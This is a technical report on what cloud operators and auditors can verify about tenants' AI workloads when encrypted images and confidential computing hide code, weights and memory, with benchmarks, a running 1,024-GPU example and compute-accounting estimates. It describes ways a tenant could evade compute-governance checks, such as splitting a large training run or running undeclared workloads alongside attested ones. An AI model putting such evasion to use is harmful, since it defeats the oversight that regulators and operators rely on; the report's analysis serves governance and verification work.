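# What cloud operators can verify about encrypted AI workloads

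## Who wants to check what, and where encryption gets in the way

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. For artificial intelligence, these are mostly servers packed with GPUs, chips that quickly do the arithmetic behind AI models. The *operator* owns and runs the servers, and its customer, the *tenant*, decides what runs on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses *workload* for a computing task, meaning a particular piece of software on a particular set of machines. Training a model and answering questions with the finished model are separate workloads.

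Cloud operators could once, at least technically, see what their tenants were running. Two kinds of encryption now prevent this. Tenants can bring an *encrypted image*, a packaged copy of their software that can't be read without a key, which the operator need not hold. *Confidential computing* keeps a program's memory encrypted while it runs. Meanwhile, pressure on operators to know more has grown. Heim and colleagues want them to keep records of large AI customers, check what those customers do, and in some cases cut them off. Whether an operator can do any of this for software it cannot read depends a good deal on who is asking and what they want to know.

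### The parties

| Party | What it controls | What it wants to hide | What it wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Servers, network, power | Its other tenants' data, details of its own systems | Whether the tenant's software is harmless and within the contract |
| Tenant | The software and its settings | Code, training data, business plans | Whether the operator can read or alter any of it |
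| Model owner | The model | The model's learned numbers and its design | Whether only approved software can load the model |
| User | The questions sent to the model | Those questions and the answers | Who else can read or store them |
| Auditor | Nothing on the machines | Usually little | Whether the others' claims are true, and whether they left anything out |

Cloud operators have a commercial reason to be unable to see what their customers run, but they also have reasons to distrust it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a service provider that wants to assure model owners and users that it cannot access their models and data. Cohere, which sells access to language models, offers the same assurance about itself. Its *Security Model* lists both its own staff and the cloud provider among those who cannot read a customer's prompts. But the chip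 maker NVIDIA points out that a tenant's workload may contain malicious code or try to break out into the host machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats this risk as one side of a three-way distrust among operators, model owners and the people whose data goes in.

Tenants have more obvious reasons to distrust the operator. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes how administrators can read memory and extract prompts or models, and how other tenants on the same server may pick up traces of a program through shared hardware. Some tenants have no established operator to rely on. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Manifold's compute network, which is open to outside hardware providers and uses encryption to keep each machine's owner from accessing the models and data on it.

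One company can hold several of these roles. A firm that trains its own model and rents servers to offer it to the public is both tenant and model owner. Some AI developers run their own data centres, which makes them both operator and tenant. An auditor then gets the records of power use and the declaration about the workload from the same interested party, whereas a separate operator would be somewhat independent of the tenant. For this reason, Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not escape oversight by booking its computing as internal use.

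### How an operator can read an ordinary server

A clinic might rent half of a server with 512 gigabytes of memory to run a program that transcribes consultations, while a game studio rents the other half. Each gets a *virtual machine*, which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. The operator's *hypervisor*, a layer of software beneath the virtual machines, divides the server between them. It shares out processor time and keeps tables that translate the memory addresses each virtual machine uses into real locations in the server's memory chips. When the clinic's program stores a sentence at address 1,000, the processor consults the clinic's table and puts the sentence at, say, location 274,001,000.

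The studio cannot reach that sentence because no entry in its table leads there, but the hypervisor can. It manages the tables and runs with higher privileges than either tenant, so an administrator can have it copy that location, or the clinic's entire half, during the transcription. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on one chip maker's remedy, that whoever controls an ordinary hypervisor can dump memory, extract encryption keys from it and change code as it runs. Cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits, which restrain staff but do not remove their access.

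Operators' security teams can also use this access to find malware that has hidden itself from a virtual machine's own operating system. They read the machine's memory from the hypervisor, a practice called virtual machine introspection. When a tenant uses confidential computing to keep out prying administrators, it also blocks this check, because the hardware denies the hypervisor access to the protected memory. *RealmEye* (2026), which deals with confidential computing on Arm processors, describes an intruder who gets into a protected virtual machine through a software flaw, copies the model and covers the traces, all without the hypervisor being able to detect it.

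### The basic terms

Data needs separate protection when it is stored, sent over a network or used in a calculation. Encryption *at rest* protects stored data, so a thief who takes the disk can't read the data without the key. Encryption *in transit* protects data moving over a network, as when a browser connects to a bank. Encryption *in use* protects the working memory of a running program, which the processor decrypts only inside the chip.

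Protection for data during processing took longest to arrive because a model's calculations need the actual values of its inputs and learned numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge methods for computing on encrypted values without decrypting them still too immature for AI at scale. A program therefore has to decrypt its data first, and on an ordinary server the hypervisor can then access the plain values. *Confidential computing*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also notes that unauthorised people may read or change data during processing, for instance in a cloud service.

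A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the model does better at some task, and that deployment uses the weights to turn a user's input into an output.

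A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from all other software on the machine, including the operator's. In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for this technology, requires a TEE to provide some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside, or alter the code. The consortium defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by a hardware-based TEE with attestation.

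A *confidential VM* is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, running inside a TEE, so tenants can move existing software into it with little rewriting. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. *GPU confidential mode* extends the protection to an attached AI chip. NVIDIA supports it on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms, according to *Confidential AI Solutions*.

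The hardware records a *measurement*, which is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded at launch. A hash is a short number computed from a file or a sequence of files, and changing one byte produces a different number. The measurement therefore identifies the software without revealing it, but only to someone who already knows which software produces that number.

An *attestation report* gives the measurement and the hardware's state, and is signed with a key held in the chip. The recipient checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. Some writers use "attestation" far more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about a model's performance or fairness, and to documents recording its approved uses. A supplier who calls a model "attested" in that sense may have no hardware signature.

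### Five questions

People who ask what is running on a server may mean any of the following.

1. Who is the tenant?
2. How much computing does the tenant use?
3. What kind of job is it, for instance training a model, or *inference*, which is using a finished model to produce answers?
4. Exactly which code and which model does the tenant run?
5. Is anything else running?

Heim and colleagues separate the first four, which they call identity verification, compute accounting, workload classification and detailed workload verification. In 2024 they rated how feasible each was for an operator. They rated identity checks as likely feasible for large customers, given a rigorous process. They thought operators could estimate the amount of computing and could probably recognise large training and inference jobs, in both cases mostly from technical and billing data that operators already have. Operators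 could not establish a customer's exact code or data without looking at it directly, they wrote, although confidential computing might change this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats that rating and still classes the use of TEEs on AI chips for regulatory purposes as research and development.

Answering one question about a workload often doesn't answer another. Suppose a rule requires developers to report any training run above a certain number of operations. Heim and colleagues raise the case of a tenant that exceeds this number in total but says it trained several smaller models, each below the threshold. The operator knows who the customer is, how many operations it used and that the job was training, but all of this is equally consistent with one large unreported model. To distinguish the two, the operator would need to know how the work was divided, which the total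 doesn't show. Similarly, when a tenant serves a chat model to the public, its traffic may look exactly like inference even if the model is stolen.

The fifth question matters because an accurate report on one program doesn't show what else is running. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) describes an auditor who checks a confidential VM's attestation report and finds the approved software. The hypervisor on the same machine could start a second confidential VM with another model and no monitoring. The hardware isolates the two VMs, so neither report contains any trace of the other. The auditor lacks *completeness*, an assurance that nothing is running beyond what has been declared or attested. Even small gaps can matter. Gloria Z roughly estimates that if a data centre with 10,000 GPUs left 1% of its capacity undeclared, the hidden chips, at 10<sup>15</sup>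 operations per second each, would take about 100 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty.

A cloud operator knows how many virtual machines it has started and on which servers, but wants to check what else might be happening inside them. An outside auditor has to consider that there may be servers nobody has disclosed.

### Inspecting and verifying

To *verify* a claim about a workload is to gain grounds for believing it, which may not require *inspecting* the workload, that is, reading its code, data or weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* aims for regulators to be able to confirm claims about how computing is used without necessarily seeing a developer's proprietary details.

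Verification needs a claim. The literature calls the party that makes the claim the *prover* and the party that wants to be convinced the *verifier*. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the prover states which code, data and intermediate versions went into training a set of weights. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the prover runs a whole computing cluster and claims that no undeclared workload ran on it. These claims differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. If a tenant makes no claim, the operator has nothing to verify and can only interpret outside signals.

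Inspection and verification overlap in practice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a verifier's representative might read sensitive data in a controlled room while the prover watches, and leave with only what they can remember. This uses inspection for verification while limiting what leaks. Inspection also has limits. A copy of a server's memory shows only what was there when someone made the copy, and even a person with a model's complete weights has to test the model to learn how it behaves.

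Encryption in use prevents inspection from the hypervisor but also provides a new tool for verification, the attestation report. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that confidential computing might make detailed checks possible. However, attestation was designed to let tenants check an environment controlled by an operator they distrust. Asad and colleagues explain it from the point of view of a customer who wants proof that their software runs unaltered on somebody else's machine. The software inside the virtual machine requests the report, and the customer, or someone the customer deals with, checks it. An operator that wants to learn about a tenant it distrusts is using the same evidence in the opposite direction, and will generally need the tenant's help to get the report and to find out what software the report's measurement represents.

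Even then, the claim may cover less than the operator would like. Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies an image without establishing how it behaves, and that the hardware measures an image with a back door as accurately as any other.

### A running example

A tenant rents 128 servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each for 30 days, a total of 1,024 GPUs and 737,280 GPU-hours. The tenant brings an encrypted image, turns on confidential mode, and declares that it will serve an open-weight chat model, whose weights anyone can download.

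NVIDIA's hardware allows for this arrangement. NVIDIA states that eight B200s, which are Blackwell-generation GPUs, can work together in one server in confidential mode, with the links between them encrypted. It also states that inference runs at up to 98% of its unprotected speed. That is the vendor's own best case, but it suggests that a tenant loses little speed by switching the mode on. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its software for running protected containers, requires every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine. With that software, the tenant has 128 confidential VMs, one per server.

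The model's owner has already published the weights, so it has nothing left to keep secret. The tenant still has an ordinary reason to use encryption, because its users may type medical or legal details into the chat and would prefer that no administrator read them. An auditor has a copy of the declaration and asks the operator whether it is true.

The operator has a contract, a payment, its own meters and a one-sentence declaration. A tenant could place the same order, with the same settings, to train a new model on those 1,024 GPUs, to serve a model it had stolen, or to run the declared chat service on 100 of the servers and something else on the other 28.

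## What encrypted images and confidential computing hide from the operator

The tenant with the 1,024 GPUs uploads an encrypted disk image. Each of the 128 servers starts a virtual machine from the image, loads the model into ordinary memory, copies it to the GPUs and begins taking prompts from users. An operator can normally read the job's data at any of these points. An encrypted image keeps the operator from reading the disk, a confidential VM does the same for the server's memory, and GPU confidential mode does so for data on the GPUs.

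### Who holds the key to the image

Storage systems usually encrypt a disk with a *data key* and encrypt the data key with a second key, often called the *master key*. Whoever can use the master key can recover the data key and read the disk. An auditor who knows that a disk is encrypted, but not who can use the master key, therefore knows very little about who can read the disk.

The operator often holds the key to an encrypted image. In that case, a thief who takes a drive from the data centre gets nothing useful, but the operator's storage system decrypts every block on its way to the virtual machine, and staff with the right permissions can do the same. The operator can therefore read the image at any time, even before the virtual machine starts.

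Tenants can also create their own master key in the operator's key service. They decide which programs may use the key, get a log of each use, and can withdraw it. But the operator runs the service, and the operator's storage system still needs the data key to serve the disk. While the virtual machine is running, only access rules, logs and the contract stop the operator from reading the disk.

A tenant that wants more than this can keep the key to itself and have the virtual machine do the decrypting, so that the operator stores only ciphertext. But a computer can't start from a fully encrypted disk, because some program has to run first and fetch the key. That program has to be unencrypted, and on an ordinary server the operator could alter it to pass the key on. The operator could also leave the program alone and copy the key from memory once it arrives.

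On an ordinary server, encrypting a disk image with a tenant-held key protects its contents only while the image is not in use. If the image contains 300 gigabytes of secret weights, an operator that copies the disk gets apparently random bytes. A few minutes after start-up, however, the virtual machine has decrypted the weights into memory, where the hypervisor can copy them in plain form. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls this a "critical exposure window", although for a chat service it lasts as long as the service runs.

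Containers, which package a program without a full operating system, raise the same problem at an earlier step, because the host machine normally downloads and unpacks the container image and so needs the decryption key. In the design NVIDIA describes, each group of containers runs in a small confidential VM, which downloads and unpacks the image itself. A key broker can withhold the key until it has accepted an attestation report from that VM. This check also deals with the altered start-up program.

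### How a confidential VM protects memory

The memory controller is the part of the processor that moves data to and from the memory chips. For each confidential VM, the hardware generates a random key and stores it where ordinary software cannot read it. The controller encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on its way back, but only for the VM that owns the key. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, stress that the hypervisor and the host operating system never have these keys.

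If a clinic transcribes consultations in a confidential VM on an AMD processor, a cloud administrator who copies a transcribed sentence from the memory chips gets ciphertext. On an Intel processor with TDX, a read from outside the VM doesn't return usable data either.

With encryption alone, the hypervisor could still tamper with the clinic's memory without reading it. Because the hypervisor assigns memory, it could redirect the clinic's address 1,000 to another of the clinic's own pages (a page is a block of 4,096 bytes). The controller would decrypt this page correctly, and the program would continue with the wrong data. The hypervisor could also save a page's ciphertext and put it back later, for instance to restore a password that the clinic had since changed.

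AMD's original confidential computing technology, SEV, encrypted a VM's memory but did not stop the hypervisor from overwriting or remapping it. SEV-SNP adds a table, maintained with the processor's help, that records which VM owns each physical page and the address at which the VM expects to find it. The processor checks this table when it translates an address, and blocks the access if the hypervisor tries to write to a VM's page or has mapped it to a different address. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, accept the older SEV as the minimum for use with NVIDIA's GPUs but recommend SEV-SNP because of these attacks. An auditor who is told only that a server "uses SEV" should therefore ask which version.

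Intel's TDX moves control of the address tables for private memory from the hypervisor to the TDX module, a small piece of Intel-signed software that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor can't enter. The hypervisor has to request each page addition or removal from the module, which rejects any request that would place one page at two addresses. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) explains that a TDX attestation report includes a measurement of the module because the tenant now has to trust it instead of the hypervisor. Both designs keep out the operator's software, but not necessarily someone with tools attached to the memory chips.

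A confidential VM also leaves some of its memory unprotected so that it can exchange data with disks and network cards that the operator controls. It marks these pages as shared, and the hypervisor can read them, so the tenant has to encrypt anything that passes through them. Even with the hardware set up correctly, a tenant can easily expose users' prompts in these pages. This happens if the chat service accepts unencrypted connections, or if the tenant lets the operator's load balancer, the machine that spreads users over the servers, end the encrypted connection.

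### How GPU confidential mode works

A confidential VM with an ordinary GPU has to send the model and the prompts to a chip outside its protection. GPU confidential mode extends that protection to the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the AI computation as running within one protected domain that covers both the CPU and the GPU.

1. At start-up, the GPU and the driver software inside the confidential VM agree on session keys.
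2. The driver encrypts the data and puts it in a *bounce buffer*, a stretch of shared memory that the hypervisor can read.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over the PCIe link, which connects it to the processor, and decrypts it into memory that the hypervisor can't read.
4. The GPU sends results back the same way.

The driver also encrypts its commands to the GPU, so the operator can't see which calculations the tenant starts. The hypervisor keeps access to a small set of the GPU's control registers, enough to manage the device.

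The bounce buffer is a workaround for the lack of hardware encryption on the link between the processor and the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe its replacement, in which the processor lets the GPU access the confidential VM's memory directly and hardware at both ends encrypts the link. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Asad and Grunseid report that it was not yet available on the servers they tested in 2026.

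Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. On Blackwell servers, the hardware encrypts this traffic too. On the older Hopper generation, the traffic is unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode, and a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that someone who tapped the connection could read it. The hypervisor still can't read it because it has no access to the wires.

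Confidential mode also removes many of the tools operators and engineers use to monitor a GPU. Performance counters normally record such things as how many instructions of each type the GPU has executed and how heavily it uses its memory. These counters could reveal secrets indirectly, so the hardware disables them. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for one of its profiling tools rules out profiling in any confidential mode. Timing also becomes unreliable. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual function for timing GPU operations could return negative numbers, and they had to use a different clock.

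*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and data transfers, which a regulator could adapt to meter AI computing. Confidential mode turns these counters off. A developer mode turns them back on, but the attestation report shows when that mode is active, so an operator can't secretly put a tenant's GPUs into it.

Asad and Grunseid could still record the power draw and overall utilisation of GPUs in confidential mode. But they controlled the virtual machine, so their test doesn't show that an operator locked out of it could get the same utilisation figure. The operator can still measure electricity use with its own meters.

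### What the operator can read in each set-up

The last column of the table applies when the tenant holds its own disk key and releases it only inside the confidential VM. If the tenant keeps its key in the operator's key service, the second column applies, because the operator can technically still read the disk while the machine runs.

| | Ordinary VM, unencrypted disk | Encrypted disk, operator-held key | Encrypted disk, tenant-held key | Confidential VM with confidential GPUs |
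|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Yes | Yes | Only with a key taken from memory | No |
| Memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only pages the VM shares |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, once loaded | No |
| Prompts | Yes, in memory | Yes, in memory | Yes, in memory | No, unless the tenant exposes them in traffic or logs |
| GPU counters | Yes, if its tools have access to the GPU | Yes, if its tools have access to the GPU | Yes, if its tools have access to the GPU | No, the hardware disables them |
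| Network traffic | Addresses, volume and timing; contents if unencrypted | Same | Same | Same |
| Power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Disk encryption by itself hides very little from an operator that is willing to look in memory. Confidential computing, in the last column, hides nearly everything else the operator loses access to. In the running example, it prevents a simple check that the operator could do on an ordinary server with the tenant's permission, which is to compare the weights in memory with the public file of the declared model.

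Network traffic looks the same to the operator in every column because the operator owns the cables and switches, regardless of what happens inside the server. It sees who connects, when, and how much they send. A tenant's own encryption hides the contents, but in an ordinary VM the operator can still read messages in memory before encryption or after decryption.

### What confidential mode costs

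If confidential mode were slow, only tenants with something serious to protect would use it, and the operator could infer something from its use. NVIDIA reports that confidential mode reaches up to 98% of normal inference speed, based on tests of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on a server with Blackwell Ultra chips. That figure is from the better end of NVIDIA's results, which show losses between 1.0% and 7.5% depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests.

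Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with confidential mode on and off on a single server with eight B200 GPUs. They work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but may have an interest in confidential computing doing well. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100, an older GPU, on Google Cloud for Mozilla. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, calculated as a share of the slower, confidential speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are about 15% and 17.5%.

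| Test | Hardware | Job | Share of normal speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Blackwell Ultra server | Inference, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Inference, adapted software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Inference, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Inference, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training, 16-bit numbers | About 10–12% |
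| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Inference | About 15–17.5% |

The gap between under 1% and 39% on the same type of chip comes from software. The encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work. A language model produces text one token (roughly a word fragment) at a time, and each step can involve many commands, so the delays add up. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. The software issued about 185 commands per step, which at 12 microseconds each adds 2.2 milliseconds, almost all of the difference. Software that records the whole sequence and submits it as a single command avoids most of this delay.

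The other large loss comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. Ordinarily the GPU starts the next step during the copy. In confidential mode it has to wait, unless the serving software hands the copying to a separate worker. Asad and Grunseid had to add that feature themselves, and NVIDIA also used modified software in its tests. A tenant who turns on confidential mode with the software version already installed may therefore lose a third of its speed. Wang and colleagues did not profile their system closely enough to identify the cause of their 15–17.5% loss.

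With several GPUs, encryption also reduces NVLink's bandwidth by roughly 10 to 18%, a loss that software can't remove. The effect on performance depends on how much data the GPUs exchange, which is a lot while they read a prompt and little while they write an answer. For prompts of 1,024 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% when the answers had 256 tokens but only about 1% when they had 2,048. Training loses more than typical inference because the GPUs exchange a lot of data at every step. One model with 41 billion weights needed 15.8 seconds per training step with encryption, compared with 13.95 without it. With a more compact 8-bit number format, which speeds up the arithmetic but not the exchanges, the loss rose to 20%.

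Averages can also hide a capacity problem. Wang and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous requests until each system's throughput stopped rising. With the larger of their two models, throughput levelled off at 0.84 requests per second in confidential mode, at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary system's kept rising to 1.01. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a first estimate for similar single-GPU set-ups.

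On the 1,024 rented GPUs, a 3% loss equals about 31 GPUs and a 17.5% loss about 179. A company whose users type in medical details could reasonably accept either loss, so an operator shouldn't treat the use of confidential mode as a sign that the tenant has something to hide. More tenants will probably choose it. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked wider use of confidential computing fourth in importance among measures to secure AI.

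### How far it scales

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) relies on an earlier publication when it states that confidential computing does not yet support jobs that use several GPUs. The statement is out of date because NVIDIA had already released a mode that places eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential VM, although this mode does not encrypt NVLink traffic.

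Support for confidential computing across eight GPUs took longer to arrive on Blackwell. NVIDIA's operations guide from late 2025 covers only the single-GPU mode and Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who had tried eight GPUs in a confidential VM reported that NVLink didn't appear at all, and was told that a later driver would support it. A user then confirmed that eight B200s worked with the new version. Asad and Grunseid's tests confirmed this by serving and training models on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink.

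A cluster needs many more GPUs than the eight in one server. The tenant in the running example has 128 separate confidential VMs, which its own software must connect over encrypted network links. The connection is slow because data can't take the usual direct route. Clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card transfer data straight to and from GPU memory, but NVIDIA (2025) lists it as unsupported in confidential mode. Data must instead go from the GPU through a bounce buffer to the processor, across the network, and through another bounce buffer on the other side. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second between processor and GPU on this encrypted path. A 400-gigabit network card, which such servers often have for each GPU, could carry up to 50 gigabytes per second.

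The slow path would barely affect the declared chat service, because each server can hold its own copy of the model and answer its own users. A single training run over all 128 servers would have to send its updates through that path repeatedly. Confidential mode therefore hinders training, one of the possible hidden uses, but does not rule it out. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes methods that need so little communication that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

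NVIDIA's next step is to protect a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would offer the system from the second half of the year, and NVIDIA now marks it as available. The claim that confidential mode works across all 72 GPUs at close to normal speed still comes only from NVIDIA, because the tests by Asad and Grunseid and by Wang and colleagues predate any use of the rack. The largest independently tested system is one server with eight GPUs.

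All of these measurements concern NVIDIA's chips and don't carry over to accelerators from AMD, Google, Amazon or others. A confidential VM protects its own memory whatever device is attached, but once it sends data to an accelerator, the protection of that data depends on what the accelerator supports. An operator or auditor who is told that a job on another maker's chips is "confidential" should ask whether "confidential" covers the accelerator and the links between accelerators or only the CPU.

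Operators can normally divide one large GPU among several tenants, but NVIDIA doesn't support this in confidential mode, and CENSUS found it unavailable in an outside test on Google Cloud in 2025. A confidential tenant therefore gets whole GPUs, but not always a whole server. According to the vendor Super Protocol, several confidential VMs can run on the same machine in single-GPU mode, each with its own GPU, so an eight-GPU server may contain up to eight unrelated confidential jobs.

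### What the operator can still do

An operator that can't read a job can still stop it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential VMs lists powering off the machine, blocking the network and refusing to launch the VM. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for containers adds that the operator can delete a running group of containers or take a server out of use. Confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability. The operator can also slow a job down, since it controls processor time, network bandwidth and the power supply.

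The operator usually decides whether to offer confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* describes a setting for each server in a cluster, which the cluster's administrator can check and change. An operator therefore knows which servers are in confidential mode, unless it rents out bare machines and leaves the hypervisor to the tenant. It can also require tenants who use the mode to meet conditions, such as sharing attestation reports or identifying themselves more thoroughly. Control over the mode probably gives the operator its best bargaining position, which is strongest before the job starts.

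An operator can cut off a whole virtual machine, but it can't end a single program inside it, delete a stolen file or remove one abusive user. If it suspects that 28 of the 128 servers are doing something undeclared, it can switch them off and wait for the tenant to complain, but this might interrupt a legitimate chat service.

### Which security services it loses

Encrypted images and confidential computing stop much of the malware detection that some tenants rely on the operator to do. The operator loses disk scans as well as virtual machine introspection. Many security products scan a copy of the disk so the tenant doesn't have to install anything, but if the tenant holds the key, the copy is ciphertext. Support staff also can't attach their usual debugging tools to a crashed VM. NVIDIA counts the exclusion of such tools as one of the protections, and it is one from the tenant's point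 of view.

NVIDIA's threat model excludes malicious images and flaws in the program that serves the model, so confidential mode doesn't stop the kind of intruder *RealmEye* describes. The usual substitute for checks from the hypervisor is a monitoring program inside the virtual machine. The tenant must agree to install it, and an intruder with full control of the machine may be able to disable it.

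NVIDIA still leaves monitoring and incident response to the operator. Suppose the operator's network sensors show one of the 128 servers sending large amounts of data to an unknown address at night. On an ordinary server, the security team could copy the memory, isolate the machine and study the copy. With confidential computing, the team can block the traffic or turn the machine off, but turning it off destroys the evidence, because the memory key disappears with the virtual machine and the GPU erases its memory when it resets. Only the tenant, who may be the one sending the data, can inspect the memory before then.

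## What the operator can establish from outside

An operator that can't see into the 128 servers still has a customer file, a bill, electricity meters and network switches. With these it can find out who the customer is and how much computing the customer could have done. It can also make an informed guess about whether the job is training or inference.

The table's columns on collection and falsification mostly follow Heim and colleagues' 2024 findings, which drew on cloud companies' privacy policies and six interviews. The last column updates those findings for confidential mode.

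| Check | Data | Does the operator already collect it? | Can the tenant falsify it? | Does it survive confidential mode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, documents, payment details, login addresses | Yes | Much of it | Yes |
| Billing records | Machines, hours, storage, data moved in and out | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Compute accounting, upper bound | Billing records and the GPUs' peak speed | Yes | Hardly, but the tenant can split a job between accounts or companies | Yes |
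| Compute accounting, measured | Power use, GPU counters | Power usually, counters sometimes | Only by changing the job, at a cost in performance | Power yes, counters no |
| Classification from power and network | Power over time, traffic between servers | Usually, but not in fine detail | Only by changing the job, at a cost in performance | Yes |
| Classification from GPU readings | Utilisation, memory use, temperature | Some operators do | Easily, if the tenant's own software supplies the readings | Only with the tenant's help |

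### Who the customer is

To open an account, a customer gives a name, an address and a payment method, and the operator records the devices and network addresses the customer logs in from. Some operators also ask for government identity documents. Heim and colleagues warn that a customer can fake much of this, and mention a website that claimed to use neural networks to produce photos of fake identity cards.

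Forged documents are less useful to a customer as large as the one in the running example. At an illustrative price of two dollars per GPU-hour, 737,280 GPU-hours would cost almost 1.5 million dollars, and a payment of that size is hard to make anonymously. Few customers rent on this scale, so an operator can examine each of them closely. Banks call this enhanced due diligence. They find out who ultimately owns or controls a company, and for risky clients they may commission an intelligence report. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators use these methods for customers who rent enough GPUs to train the most advanced models. In 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring identity checks for foreign cloud customers.

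Identity checks take place before any server starts, so confidential mode doesn't affect them, but they don't show who uses the servers afterwards. A well-known company may resell part of its capacity or give a partner its login details. An operator should therefore ask who will use the servers as well as who is paying, and the contract should make the tenant responsible for the accuracy of both answers. If either turns out to be false, the operator at least knows whom to hold to account.

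### What the bill shows

An operator knows which machines a customer rented and for how long, and how much data the customer stored and moved in or out, because it bills for these things. Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for customers to alter these billing records.

The tenant's order can give the operator a clue about the job. The chat service in the running example would barely use a fast network between all 128 servers, so if the tenant paid extra for one, the operator could reasonably ask why.

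Microsoft used business records in 2025 to investigate a customer without reading the customer's data. On 6 August, The Guardian reported claims by several people that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, and said its terms of service prohibit this kind of use.

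In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review used the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that Microsoft never accessed the customer's content. The review found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including information on the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions of a unit within the ministry. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) dates the announcement to 25 September.

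An operator can't tell from a large storage bill that the stored files are phone calls. Smith acknowledges that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The records helped Microsoft test someone else's accusation, but they probably wouldn't have prompted one by themselves. By Smith's account, which doesn't mention encryption, policy kept Microsoft from reading the content. An operator that couldn't read the content because of confidential computing could have carried out the same review and reached the same decision.

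### How much computing the tenant could have done

The simplest form of compute accounting multiplies the number of GPUs by their peak speed and by the rental time. A B200 can perform about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and 30 days have 2.592 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds. For the running example this gives:

1,024 × 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 2.592 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

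This is an upper bound. Real jobs run well below peak speed because GPUs spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of peak, the tenant would perform about 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Suppose a rule requires developers to report training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The upper bound is higher than that, so the operator can't rule out a reportable run from the bill alone. To reach the threshold, the tenant would have to keep all 1,024 GPUs at 84% of peak speed for the whole month. This is unlikely, as Heim and colleagues assumed 34% for a very large training run. But an auditor who has to confirm that no such run took place would need stronger evidence.

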